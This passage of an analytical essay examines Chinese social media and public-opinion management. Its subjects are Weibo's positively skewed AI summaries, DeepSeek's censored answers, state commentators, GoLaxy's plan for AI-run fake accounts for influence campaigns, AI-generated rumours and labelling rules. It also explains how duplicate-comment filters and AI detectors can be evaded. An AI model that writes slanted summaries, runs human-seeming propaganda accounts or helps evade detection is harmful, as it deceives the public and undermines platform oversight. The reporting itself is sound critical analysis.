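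In *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such summaries reflect users' mood. They listed 11,628 hashtags that had trended in November 2024 and found summaries for 2,421 of them. Weibo's software writes each summary from a small sample of posts, about nine per hashtag on average. The researchers collected the summaries, the sampled posts and the other posts with the same hashtags from a seven-day period. A sentiment model then scored each text on a scale from roughly −2 (negative) to 2 (positive).

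| Text | Number | Average sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All posts with the hashtags | 644,485 | 0.39 |
| Posts Weibo sampled | 22,172 | 0.45 |
| Summaries | 2,421 | 1.04 |

Liu and colleagues found that the summaries were 0.65 points more positive than the posts they were meant to represent. Sampling accounted for 0.06 points of this bias and summarising for 0.59, about nine-tenths.

The evidence about sampling is also weaker than it first appears. For 1,939 of the 2,421 hashtags, the sentiment of all posts differed significantly from the midpoint of the sampled ones. But the test treated that midpoint as exact, although it came from only about nine posts. If scores followed a bell curve, roughly three-quarters of such tests would be significant even if the nine posts were chosen at random from a typical hashtag. The average shift of 0.06 is better evidence, because chance would rarely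 produce it across so many hashtags, but it is small on a four-point scale.

The shift from sampled posts to summaries is much harder to attribute to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.62. But part of it could come from the measurement, because summaries are longer and more polished than typical posts, and a sentiment model might score calm, well-organised prose as more positive even if it describes the same complaints. Liu and colleagues relied on the model's general record and didn't report checking its scores against human readers. The group sizes in their later analysis imply that 642 of the 2,209 summaries were negative, and these belonged to hashtags whose posts were also much more negative.

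That later analysis tested whether the summaries changed what people wrote and found no effect distinguishable from zero. It compared posts before and after a hashtag's last appearance on the trending list, for hashtags with and without summaries. Where the summary was positive, later posts became 0.041 points less positive relative to the comparison group (standard error 0.041). Where it was negative, the difference was 0.013 (standard error 0.059).

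These results probably understate the effect summaries can have today. In late 2024 the feature existed only in the mobile app, appeared only after enough users had requested it, and was collapsed within the search results. By May 2025 the website had a separate tab for it. People may also believe a summary without posting anything, so a count of later posts would miss them.

### Three possible causes

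Liu and colleagues noticed that Weibo's software tended to sample posts by influential users and verified institutions. Institutions such as hospitals and government offices usually write more positively than angry patients do, so a system that favours popular or trusted accounts could pick positive posts without measuring sentiment. To test this, researchers could compare sampled and unsampled posts from accounts of the same type, with similar numbers of followers and likes. If the sampled posts were no more positive, account status and engagement would be enough to explain the selection. However, a preference for these accounts could explain only the 0.06 points from sampling.

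Model training is a more likely source of the other 0.59. Developers train language models to be polite and constructive, so a model may turn "these crooks have robbed us again" into "some users called for greater transparency". To test this, researchers could give the same nine posts and neutral instructions to several Chinese and foreign models, and ask people to write summaries as well. If all the models were more positive than the people, the cause would be a general tendency of language models. If only Weibo's model was, researchers would need to examine that model or its instructions.

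Policy could affect both steps through the accounts Weibo trusts, the model's training or an instruction to emphasise "positive energy". The September 2025 campaign came too late to affect these summaries, but the demand for positive content is much older. If policy matters, the shift should be larger for complaints about officials than for equally angry complaints about a football team, and it should have grown after the campaign began. Weibo's instructions to the model would be the most direct evidence. Liu and colleagues discuss China's political environment as background but didn't test its effect.

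All three explanations rely on posts that were still online when the researchers collected their data, several weeks after the discussions. The average of 0.39 therefore excludes anything that Weibo or its users had already deleted. If the deleted posts were mostly angry, the summaries differed even more from what people originally wrote.

### Language models in Weibo search

Weibo has promoted its own language model, Zhiwei, and has built DeepSeek, a model from the Chinese company of the same name, into its services. According to Global Voices, searches on certain topics produce the official narrative. Chinese rules require public generative AI services to uphold "Socialist Core Values", so some of this slant is already in the model before Weibo adds any controls.

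DeepSeek's answers became more restrictive during 2025. Alex Colville of the China Media Project asked its R1 model to list China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea. An early version gave a detailed answer that tilted subtly towards the official view. The version released that May gave less detail and a more emphatic defence of China's position. DeepSeek altered or suppressed 85% of its answers on sensitive topics, according to a US congressional committee report that Taiwan's foreign ministry publicised. The committee criticises the Chinese government, and the figure depends heavily on which questions it chose.

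These results are for DeepSeek, and Weibo's search tool may decline more or fewer questions. A company that builds a model into search can block a question before it reaches the model, choose which posts to give the model, and check the answer before showing it. A user who asks about Tiananmen and gets a refusal at least knows that the subject is restricted. But if Weibo has deleted the original accusation about the villa, the tool may accurately summarise the remaining posts, most of which repeat the county's statement, and the user would have no way to tell that anyone had disagreed.

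## How officials monitor opinion and post in reply

In the villa case, an opinion monitoring service alerted the county's publicity office before the topic reached the trending list. ChinaFile's *Message Control*, a study of about 3,100 procurement notices that Chinese authorities issued between January 2007 and August 2020, describes in detail what buyers of such services want. The notices are good evidence of officials' intentions but not of how well the software works. ChinaFile's *Methodology* explains that the researchers had to rely on documents and outside experts because they couldn't report on the ground in China.

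### From a post to a warning

Monitoring begins with collecting posts. In 2018 Tibet's High People's Court asked for a system that covered at least 30,000 websites and 3,000 forums and collected posts from Weibo minute by minute. Police in Zherong county, Fujian province, wanted new posts within three minutes at most, and within one if possible. Some agencies also wanted to follow particular people. Tianjin's disease control centre, for example, hoped to watch "5,000 sensitive Weibo accounts".

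The software then has to identify which posts are about the same event. 郝晓玲's *网络舆情分析与管理* (2026), a Chinese university textbook on opinion monitoring, covers methods that identify a hot topic by single words, pairs of words or broader themes. The word "villa" alone would bring up holiday advertisements, but a sudden rise in posts containing both "villa" and "land bureau" probably means people are discussing one story.

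Next, the software scores the story by how angry the posts are and how fast their number is growing. Suppose the villa story gets 20 posts in the first hour, 60 in the second and 180 in the third. If the number keeps tripling, an alarm set at 1,000 posts an hour won't go off until the fifth hour, while an alarm that responds to tripling will go off in the second. But the second alarm would also go off for a subject that went from one post to three, so a useful system needs to measure both the number of posts and how fast it is growing.

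Buyers asked for other triggers. One unnamed office wanted warnings for sensitive keywords, posts with many reposts, posts by influential people, websites where controversies often break out, and sensitive dates such as the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre.

The propaganda department of Liucheng county, in Guangxi, wanted the system to trigger an emergency response within 15 minutes of finding something on its blacklist. Beijing's traffic police asked for at least three analysts to provide cover day and night, and expected 10 to 15 bulletins about sensitive posts a day. A district of Beijing required early warnings to be at least 80% accurate. If that figure refers only to the warnings sent, a system could meet it and still miss most controversies.

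### Choosing a response and checking it

Contractors often advise officials on what to do. On 7 February 2020, a company called Warming High-Tech drafted a report for the central authorities. Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor whom police had punished for warning people about COVID-19, had died hours earlier. The company said the public's "grief and indignation" required an urgent response. It recommended giving the affected regions more help and officially recognising Li's contribution, but also doing more to find and shut down rumours and hostile information from abroad.

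Officials can fix the problem, explain themselves, try to change the conversation or ask for posts to be deleted. Many offices can't order deletions themselves. In 2017 the national tax administration wanted its contractor to collect links to damaging posts so that the administration could ask the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body above the CAC, to help remove them.

The textbook divides a controversy into four stages and gives different advice for each. In the latent stage, officials should look for early signs of trouble. As the controversy forms, they should quickly publish detailed information, because rumours will otherwise fill the gap. Once it is expanding, according to the textbook, officials can no longer control it and can calm people only by giving them a satisfactory answer and preventing a repetition. As interest fades, officials should review their mistakes.

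The textbook, which trains future opinion analysts, opens with an example that resembles the villa case. In December 2008 Zhou Jiugeng, the head of a district property bureau in Nanjing, said he would investigate developers who sold homes below cost. Angry internet users looked into him and found photographs of him with an expensive watch and cigarettes costing 1,500 yuan a carton. The district dismissed him that month, and a court later sentenced him to 11 years in prison for taking bribes. The textbook calls this the first success of online anti-corruption.

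A bad response can start a second controversy. In March 2014 a fire killed one villager and injured three as they guarded disputed land in Pingdu, in Shandong province. At first people blamed the attackers and the developer. Then the city government sent more than a hundred police officers to the scene at night. A story spread that the police had seized the dead villager's body, and people turned their anger on the government.

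Online complaints can also change policy. Mei and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Government Responsiveness*, studied how Chinese cities bought vaccines between 2014 and 2019. Cities with stronger outbursts of online concern about vaccine safety moved towards more transparent purchasing and replaced small local suppliers with reputable ones from elsewhere. To separate the posts' effect from other differences between cities, they used partly accidental differences in how early social media had spread in each city. They found that anti-government posts drove the effect, so a city that had deleted all such posts might have kept its worse suppliers.

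Contractors continue to report during a crisis, which lets officials see whether a response is working. Liucheng's system was also meant to rank the county's departments by their popularity with the public. Such figures are easy to misread, because angry posts about the villa could become rarer if the county's statement convinced people, if Weibo deleted the posts, or if people moved on to other news. Some researchers now test responses on simulated users before a real controversy begins.

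### Who buys and sells monitoring

A 2016 directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, required government bodies at every level to monitor and respond to public opinion about their own work. Ohlberg (2026) writes in *Outsourcing Influence*, a report for the German Marshall Fund, that the directive boosted the industry. Propaganda departments and the police were the most frequent buyers in ChinaFile's data, but courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices bought systems too. In Beijing alone, about 40 Party and state offices each sought its own system.

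Offices duplicate each other's monitoring because each office mainly wants to know what people think of it. Departments also compete for promotions and have little reason to share data.

Many of the sellers are affiliates of state media, including *People's Daily*, the state news agency Xinhua and *China Youth Daily*. Xinhua's affiliate offers local officials a channel for reporting major incidents directly to the central authorities. Other sellers are technology firms, such as TRS, a listed company, and GoLaxy, which grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. GoLaxy was advertising an opinion monitoring system as early as 2009, and used the previous year's scandal over contaminated Sanlu milk powder to show why customers needed it. Ohlberg finds that no company dominates the market and that agencies often hire local firms.

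### What Weibo posts can predict

Qin, Strömberg and Wu used 13.2 billion posts to test independently whether Weibo can warn officials of trouble. They compared posts from 2010 to 2012 with about 600 protests, strikes, violent conflicts and anti-Japanese demonstrations recorded by Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster based in Washington. On the day before a violent conflict, users in the same prefecture (a city and its surrounding counties) published an average of 3.3 posts on the subject, compared with 0.6 on other days. Newspaper coverage gave no such warning.

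The researchers also checked coal mine accidents, which are unplanned. Posts about these rose on the day of an accident but not the day before. This makes it more likely that the posts before protests reflected real preparations or growing tension rather than a mistake in the dates.

But relying on a rise in posts would have produced many false alarms. Users had posted about anti-Japanese demonstrations in 42 of the 44 cases where one was recorded in a given place on a given day, but also in 112,486 cases where none was. If officials had investigated every case with posts, they would have found a demonstration only about once in 2,700 investigations. Machine learning did better. When Qin and colleagues examined the 100 combinations of place and day with the highest predicted probability of a strike, they found 37 strikes, including 23 missing from their original list.

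The researchers compared 200 officials who were charged with corruption to 480 who weren't but held similar jobs in nearby areas. Two to seven months before the charge, each charged official's name appeared in an average of 3.9 posts that also contained a word associated with corruption, compared with 0.4 for the others. The difference was similar 12 to 23 months before the charge, which is the basis for the claim that Weibo posts can be used to predict corruption charges a year in advance.

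This is of limited use for choosing whom to investigate. Of the 192 officials with at least one such post, the authorities later charged 67, or 35%. They charged 29% of the whole sample, so investigating everyone with a post would have worked only slightly better than picking names at random, and it would have missed the other 133 charged officials. The number of posts is more informative than whether there are any, although a few notorious officials may account for much of the difference in the averages. Some posts may also have prompted the investigations they seem to predict.

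Qin and colleagues estimate that about 668,000 posts in their data discussed specific instances of corruption before the government had acted. The photograph of the villa would have been one of many leads for officials, and the study doesn't show how many of them were true.

### How many accounts belong to the state

The same study estimates that 600,000 Weibo accounts were affiliated with the government and wrote about 4% of the posts on politics and economics. The 600,000 include state media, schools and hospitals, though people often cite the figure as a count of propaganda accounts. The researchers read the posts of 1,000 randomly chosen users, classified 2% of them as affiliated, and applied that share to the 30 million users in their data.

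Only five of the 1,000 users were government bodies or officials in the narrow sense, which gives an estimate of 150,000 accounts. With so few cases, the true number could plausibly have been between about 50,000 and 350,000. Weibo had reported about 50,000 in 2012. Some affiliated accounts gave no hint of their identity, with names such as "Falling Flowers" and "I am A Super Fan".

The share of affiliated accounts was highest in the provinces where Weibo deleted the most posts and where newspapers were most favourable to the government. Qin and colleagues take this as evidence that the accounts were mainly for propaganda. The share was also higher in historical Communist strongholds and lower in richer areas.

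Officials can reply openly from blue V accounts or pose as ordinary users, and the two kinds of reply can support each other. When the Party secretary of Ganzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, answered questions online in January 2014, the local propaganda office gave commentators a list of points to post, including praise for his abilities.

### What the official commentators write

That instruction became public when someone leaked the emails of the Internet Propaganda Office in Zhanggong, a district of Ganzhou. Until then, researchers had no reliable examples of posts by official commentators, who are called the 50 Cent Party because of a rumour that they earn half a yuan per post. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) systematically analysed 2,341 leaked emails from February 2013 to November 2014. They found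 43,757 posts that commentators had sent to the office to show that they had completed their assignments.

More than 200 government agencies, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, produced 99.3% of these posts. The researchers found no evidence of payment per post and guess that the work was part of the commentators' ordinary jobs. They looked for signs of automation and concluded that people wrote the posts. Of the posts with an identifiable location, 53% were on government websites and about a quarter were on Weibo.

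King and colleagues sorted the posts by content. About 80% were what they call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, thanks to revolutionary martyrs or "I love China". Another 14% praised officials or policies without answering anyone. Almost none argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. By contrast, of 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50 Cent Party, 65% did one or the other. Someone who angrily defends the government on Weibo is therefore probably not an official commentator, or at least not the kind who worked in Zhanggong.

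The commentators might have reported only their most harmless posts to the office. To check this, the researchers collected all the other posts they could find from 498 Weibo accounts named in the emails, 167,977 in total. Cheerleading made up a smaller share of these posts, 51%, but argument still accounted for only 6%.

The researchers looked for commentators in other places by finding accounts that had commented on or reposted a post from a county government's Weibo account and had no more than ten followers. In a random sample of 100 counties, 64% of the posts from such accounts were cheerleading and 8% either argued or taunted foreigners.

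The rule could also flag ordinary people who rarely use Weibo, so the researchers posed as users and sent private messages asking account owners whether they had experience of "online commenting" or opinion guidance. Among those who replied, 59% of the suspected commentators said yes, compared with 57% of the known commentators from the leak and 19% of a comparison group. The similarity of the first two figures is good evidence that most of the suspects were real commentators. King and colleagues suggest that all of them were, but the survey can't show this because they didn't publish the sample size and only 6.5% of the people they contacted replied.

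### Distraction or routine propaganda

The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in the western region of Xinjiang, in 2013, Zhanggong's officials circulated an email at 5:30 p.m. that described the events as terrorism. By 8 p.m. they were reporting hundreds of new posts about local economic growth and the "China Dream", Xi Jinping's slogan for national revival. King and colleagues infer that the government was trying to draw attention away from events that might lead to street protests. They theorize that changing the subject works better than arguing, because arguing keeps attention on the original complaint.

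The Shanshan burst fits this theory well, but the largest burst is harder to interpret. More than 18,000 posts, about two-fifths of the total, praised veterans and martyrs around the Qingming festival, when people honour the dead. The authorities worry about protests at Qingming because some people use it to remember the victims of Tiananmen, but a propaganda office might celebrate martyrs then even if it expected no trouble. King and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the cause of every burst or measure how much the posts distracted anyone.

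An early draft of their study drew a reply from *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper published by *People's Daily*. Its editorial defended public opinion guidance and said that Chinese society generally agreed on the need for it. The researchers treat the editorial as tacit confirmation of their findings, though the newspaper doesn't formally speak for the government. They also tested its claim of public agreement and found that 82% of the comments that took a position on the newspaper's own site supported guidance, compared with only 30% on Weibo.

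### The estimate of 448 million posts

King and colleagues estimate that official commentators wrote about 448 million posts in 2013. They reached this figure by scaling up from Zhanggong:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked posts in one year | Direct count | 30,215 |
| All commentators' posts in Zhanggong | 30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202 | 154,216 |
| Posts per internet user in Zhanggong | 154,216 ÷ (468,461 × 0.62) | 0.531 |
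| Posts in Jiangxi province | 0.531 × 20.05 million internet users | 10.65 million |
| Posts per internet user in Jiangxi | 10.65 million ÷ 14.68 million | 0.7255 |
| Posts in China | 0.7255 × 617.58 million internet users | 448 million |

The calculation multiplies by about 20 million internet users to get Jiangxi's total posts, but then divides by 14.68 million to get the posts per user. This mismatch alone raises the rate from 0.531 to 0.7255. With the same number of users in both steps, the rate stays at 0.531 and the national total is about 328 million posts.

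The result depends even more on the second step. The researchers had found 1,031 suspected accounts in Zhanggong, but only 202 appeared in the leak, so they assumed that the leak also contained only about a fifth of the posts. If it had contained all of them, the national total would be about 64 million. That is probably too low, since the survey suggests that many of the other suspected accounts were correctly identified.

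The calculation also assumes that the rest of China resembles one district, Zhanggong. The district was part of a Communist base area in the 1930s, and Qin and colleagues found more government-affiliated accounts in such places, so its rate may be unusually high. On the other hand, the calculation may leave out posts organised by the police or the Communist Youth League. The estimate suggests only that commentators wrote tens or hundreds of millions of posts a year.

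King and colleagues' figures imply that officials wrote about one in every 380 posts on commercial social media, or 212 million of about 80 billion. Another widely repeated figure, one in 178, is wrong because it counts all 448 million of the officials' posts, including those on government websites.

### Software for managing commentators

Since 2014 local governments have looked for ways to make this work faster. In 2019 Beijing's High People's Court wanted a contractor to supply 10,000 Weibo accounts and 20,000 accounts on other sites. The accounts had to appear to come from 40 cities, and at least 700 people had to be able to comment at once. ChinaFile describes this as an extreme case. The court also wanted 70,000 internet addresses in 15 provinces. Weibo now shows users' provinces, but such addresses would let a commentator in Beijing appear to live in any of those 15.

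The court's software was also meant to grade the commentators. Copied comments and comments of three characters or fewer would earn no points. Slow replies would earn fewer points. A commentator who used words that hinted at the existence of online commentators would lose six points, and the system would block the comment.

Other buyers wanted to automate commenting. In 2017 the traffic police in Lanzhou planned to use software that would recognise negative posts, then reply automatically and upvote other comments to bury them. Liucheng county wanted a library of prepared comments, with a filter to avoid posting two that were too similar. If the county in the villa case had such tools, it could push a sarcastic comment down the page without asking Weibo to delete anything.

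Most of these systems still depend on people. Ohlberg describes a product called Army Dog, which lets administrators assign tasks, distribute talking points and track each commentator's posts. The Communist Youth League can also call on a network of 20 million part-time volunteers. Commercial paid posters use many of the same methods, but they work for whoever hires them.

### GoLaxy's plans for AI

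The best-known evidence of a more automated system is 399 pages of GoLaxy documents found by Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, two researchers at Vanderbilt University. The *New York Times* first reported on the documents in August 2025. According to the copy of that report in the AI Incident Database, GoLaxy said publicly that it collected data and analysed sentiment for Chinese businesses and the government. In the documents, it claimed that it could also reshape public opinion on the government's behalf.

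The documents include a script for presenting a "smart propaganda system" called GoPro to leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In it, GoLaxy describes four functions:

1. **Following events.** The system collects political, military, diplomatic and economic material from eight million sources and picks out each day's most popular and sensitive events.
2. **Profiling targets.** It identifies the people behind an event and records their habits, political leanings and views. From 180,000 Hong Kong users of Twitter, now X, it selected more than 3,000 people and 100 opinion leaders connected with the territory's national security law.
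3. **Drafting content.** It continues a text that someone has begun, suggests source material, and rewrites one article as several with the same meaning. It can also write long texts.
4. **Operating accounts.** It posts, comments and reposts in bulk through several hundred accounts designed to look human on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram.

The data come mainly from Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States and India. Defense One (2025) reports that the documents also include profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American figures. The Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab found plans for campaigns to divide Taiwanese society, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). GoLaxy designed the system for what it calls "uncontrolled" platforms abroad, where the Chinese authorities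 can't order a company to delete posts.

The script is a sales pitch, so GoLaxy had a reason to exaggerate. It told the academy's leaders that several government bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, already used parts of the technology. But it admitted that the work had no dedicated state funding and was only at its first stage. The script refers to the Hong Kong security law as recent, so it seems to date from about 2020, and its claims about writing text would predate ChatGPT. Goldstein told SC Media that GoLaxy has since used models such as DeepSeek.

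GoLaxy denies the allegations and calls them misinformation. Goldstein told The Record that parts of the company's website began to disappear when the *Times* asked it for comment. This suggests that the company was worried about the attention, but doesn't confirm what the system could do. *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein's introduction to the archive, describes AI-driven propaganda "at scale", but a few hundred accounts aren't enough to support that description. Ohlberg reports that the accounts researchers have identified were at an early stage and didn't appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. The company had also struggled to create convincing Facebook users.

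### AI-run official accounts on Weibo

None of this shows that GoPro has ever operated on Weibo. AI is also less necessary there because, as Ohlberg points out, Chinese agencies lack staff who can write convincingly in foreign languages, whereas any county office can find someone to write a comment in Chinese. She finds that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing, although companies are adding language models to their monitoring products. A model could draft 50 replies about the villa for an official to approve, and readers couldn't tell that a model wrote them.

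Recent threat reports add little about Weibo. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two banned groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that had American targets. Another OpenAI report is more relevant to domestic use because it describes a user, apparently connected with Chinese law enforcement, who tried to get ChatGPT's help with a status report on covert operations against critics in China and abroad. The draft mentioned 300 operators in one province, and the operations used Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen to write content and profile targets. The report describes people using AI in their work and gives no evidence of accounts that run themselves.

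The evidence for human commentators on Weibo is strong, and procurement notices show that some offices wanted to automate replies years ago. There is little public evidence of official Weibo accounts run by language models, but that doesn't mean they are rare. OpenAI can monitor only the use of its own models, so it wouldn't see a county office running DeepSeek on its own computers. Weibo is much better placed to detect such accounts, but reporting them publicly would mean exposing the officials who regulate it.

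## AI-made rumours and fake accounts, and the measures against them

The Chinese authorities regularly publicise private users who deceive people with AI, but they don't advertise official accounts that use it. On 24 November 2026 the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau released ten cases of such deception from that year, which Xinhua's *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026) reproduces. One user, surnamed Ma, generated a video of visitors fleeing as the glass bridge at the Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon in Hunan broke apart. Ma's caption advised people that it was safer to stay at home, according to Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026). Another user, surnamed Wu, showed floodwater rising almost to the power lines at a night market in Guangzhou, where there had been no flood.

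In eight of the ten cases, the police said the motive was to attract attention and followers. One user invented a story about an exam candidate who had expected 715 points, received 299 and discovered that someone had swapped the papers. Others made up a factory producing toxic artificial rice, a norovirus outbreak that had closed schools in four provinces, and a seizure of smuggled rare earths worth 4.6 billion yuan. In the other two cases, a disgruntled fan forged a performer's posts, and a seller used a public figure's likeness in live-stream sales without permission.

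Some people add false claims to real news. While a scandal about one school's uniforms was popular online, two users made a video with an AI voice-over claiming that another school's uniforms contained plastic. A man in Shenzhen used AI to alter official typhoon safety notices, causing confusion that disrupted relief work, according to Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China’s cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026). Another user forged notices that schools and businesses would close.

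Companies are targets too. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes two men who made fake car-crash videos, one of which featured a recognisable brand and the head of a company. A third man claimed that a company had used AI to generate a video of its car drifting, but the video was genuine.

The police often don't name the platform, and when they did in these cases, it was Douyin or WeChat. The cases therefore illustrate the kinds of fakes Weibo has to deal with, but not how common they are on Weibo.

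### What AI changes for paid posters

Paid posters are commercial networks of people or automated accounts that clients hire to promote or attack something. Suppose a cosmetics firm wants 10,000 comments attacking a rival's face cream. At one comment a minute, people would need about 167 hours to write them, which would cost some 3,300 yuan at 20 yuan an hour. A language model might process a million tokens (word fragments) to do the same job, which would cost 5 yuan at 5 yuan per million tokens. These prices are assumptions, but the gap is so large that the exact figures hardly matter.

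The network still needs accounts, which are harder to get than text because Weibo checks users' identities. As text gets cheaper to produce, buying, renting or stealing accounts makes up a larger share of the network's costs. This is one reason regulators focus so much on the account trade.

AI can also run the accounts. The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) describes accounts that use AI to register, publish and talk to other users without a person's involvement. Between January and April 2026, Xiaohongshu dealt with more than 800,000 AI-managed accounts and nearly 150,000 AI-generated fake posts. These figures don't show how many of the accounts belonged to paid posters, and some may have been hobby accounts that their owners had automated.

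The greater variety of text makes software that looks for copied comments less effective. A simple filter splits each comment into overlapping pairs of words, or of characters in Chinese. It then divides the number of pairs that two comments share by the total number of distinct pairs across both. "This cream gave my sister a rash" and "This cream gave my cousin a rash" share four of eight pairs, so they score 0.5. "My skin turned red the day I tried it" shares no pairs with either and scores 0, even though it makes much the same accusation.

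A language model could recognise that all three comments mean the same thing, but if the cream really does cause rashes, genuine customers will write similar comments. The platform therefore has to check more than the text, such as whether 300 accounts use the same device, registered on the same afternoon or always appear under the same posts. AI makes some of these signs easier to hide, such as identical posting times, but it doesn't provide the separate phones needed to avoid sharing a device.

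### The labelling rules

China has required labels on some AI-made audio and video since 2020 and has gradually extended the requirement. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and require two kinds of label.

The visible label is for people. It might be a notice on a video's opening screen or a small "AI" in the corner of a text. For audio, the rules allow a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code (short-long, short-short). Providers of AI services must add a visible label when the content could confuse the public, though OCPL points out that the rules don't clearly define confusion.

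The other label is an identifier in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. It records that the content is AI-made, along with the provider's name or code and a reference number. Providers must embed it in everything their services generate. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the identifier must remain and the provider must keep a log for at least six months. ByteDance, the company behind Douyin, promotes watermark-free files as a benefit for paying customers of its video generator, Dreamina.

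When someone uploads a file, Weibo must check the metadata and then label the post according to what it finds:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell readers |
| --- | --- |
| An embedded identifier | The content is AI-generated |
| No identifier, but the user declares the use of AI | The content may be AI-generated |
| No identifier or declaration, but a visible AI label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that the content is AI-generated |

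Users must declare AI-made content themselves, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. Just before the rules took effect, Weibo added a tool for users to tag their own AI content and a button to report other people's "unlabeled AI content" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In May 2026 the CAC ordered platforms to make creators of short videos choose a label, such as fictional or AI-generated, before they can publish, according to China Daily's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026).

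The labelling rules work best for people who don't intend to deceive anyone. If Ma had made the bridge video with a compliant Chinese app and uploaded the original file, Weibo could have read the identifier and labelled the video immediately. But a screen recording would be a new file without the identifier. Ma could also have cropped out the visible label or used a foreign service that adds none. Someone trying to frighten people with a fake disaster is unlikely to declare that the video is AI-made, so only the last row of the table would apply.

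Sources disagree about how hard Weibo must look for traces of AI, so its duty is less clear than the table suggests. OCPL says platforms must actively detect AI-made content. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, writes in an article translated by Geopolitechs as *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* that the system does not make detection mandatory, because many websites lack the technical ability. The text of the Measures supports a position between the two. A platform must check metadata and label any suspected AI content it detects, but the Measures set no minimum for how much it must detect.

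Yu gives a similar reason for relying on metadata. Digital watermarks, hidden in the picture or sound itself, are harder to remove but too complex for many smaller sites. The identifier also records only the last platform that carried the file, to save money, so it can't show the whole route by which a fake spread.

### How often labels appear

Yu reported that after four months, platforms including Weibo, Douyin and Xiaohongshu had put prominent labels on more than 220 million items, or about 1.8 million a day. Nobody knows what share of AI-made posts this represents, because there is no reliable published estimate of the total.

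A controlled test would answer the question better. Researchers could make several hundred files with known AI tools, remove the identifiers from some, upload them all from ordinary accounts and count how many get labelled. Nobody appears to have published such a test of Chinese platforms. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites one, apparently of Western platforms, in which only 61% of uploads carrying standard AI markers received a label. The platforms also commonly removed the markers after upload. These results can't be applied directly to Weibo, but they show that platforms can fail to label even files marked as AI-generated.

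Only spot checks of AI labelling are available for China. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*, from early 2026, found an "abundance" of unlabelled AI videos on Chinese social media. *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* (Dou, 2026) reports that Xiaohongshu announced the limit on 13 February, after users complained about fake videos of public figures, which ByteDance's new model Seedance 2.0 had made highly realistic. In early June, OCPL still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Xiaohongshu and WeChat. OCPL's check caught only fakes that looked artificial, so it would have missed the most convincing ones.

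Detection software has trouble with these cases. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but 55% on real photographs with an AI-edited area. If half of the test images were untouched, 55% would be barely better than chance. Detectors can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from models they weren't trained on, and compressing an image lowers accuracy further.

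Detectors also mistake human work for AI output. Many Weibo and Xiaohongshu users complain that the platforms have flagged posts they wrote themselves as AI-made, often when the posts followed a popular template. Some digital artists now live-stream their work to prove that they drew it. OCPL suggests that false alarms lead honest users to look for ways around the detector, which increases demand for the tools that dishonest users need.

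A wrong label could discredit the woman who photographed the villa. If she had used an AI tool to remove a child from the picture, Weibo might have to label it AI-generated, and readers might conclude that she had invented the house. The Measures forbid people to harm others through improper labelling, but they don't explain how an author can get a wrong label removed.

### Police cases and court rulings

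The police use two provisions against people who spread rumours, and Xinhua prints both below the November cases. The administrative provision covers anyone who deliberately disrupts public order by spreading rumours or falsely reporting dangers, epidemics, disasters or police matters. Without a trial, the police can impose five to ten days' detention and a possible fine of up to 1,000 yuan, or a lighter penalty in minor cases.

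The criminal offence is narrower because it covers only false information about those same four subjects that seriously disrupted social order, and the person must have invented it or known it was false. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or seven if the consequences are serious. An accusation about an official's villa falls under none of the four subjects, but the police could still try to treat it as a rumour under the administrative provision.

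Ma, Wu and a man who posed as a police officer in AI-made pictures faced "criminal compulsory measures", which are not convictions but can mean detention or bail during an investigation. The people in the other seven cases received administrative penalties. Using AI isn't an element of either offence, so Ma would have been in the same position if the video had been made with ordinary editing software.

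Victims can also sue. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports a March 2026 Beijing ruling about AI-generated videos of a live-streaming host who had died. The videos falsely claimed that the host relied on pills and alcohol and was under pressure to stream 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued for damage to its own reputation. The court ordered the user to apologise and pay compensation, noting that the user had not labelled the videos or cited sources.

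The presiding judge, Wu Jiao, said that people can't use AI to escape responsibility for what they publish and should check it first. That is a reasonable demand of someone who generates fake footage, but it is harder to meet for an employee who uses an AI voice to describe real working hours anonymously, because proving the claim may require revealing who she is.

### The draft law on online abuse

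On 29 July 2026 the CAC (国家互联网信息办公室) published a draft Anti-Cyberviolence Law. It would replace scattered, weaker rules with a national statute, building on provisions the CAC has enforced since August 2024. The draft has 60 articles and would set a maximum fine of 10 million yuan for companies, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment* (2026). Consultation closed on 28 August. By early December the authorities had not announced a revised draft or the law's adoption by the legislature, so its provisions aren't yet binding.

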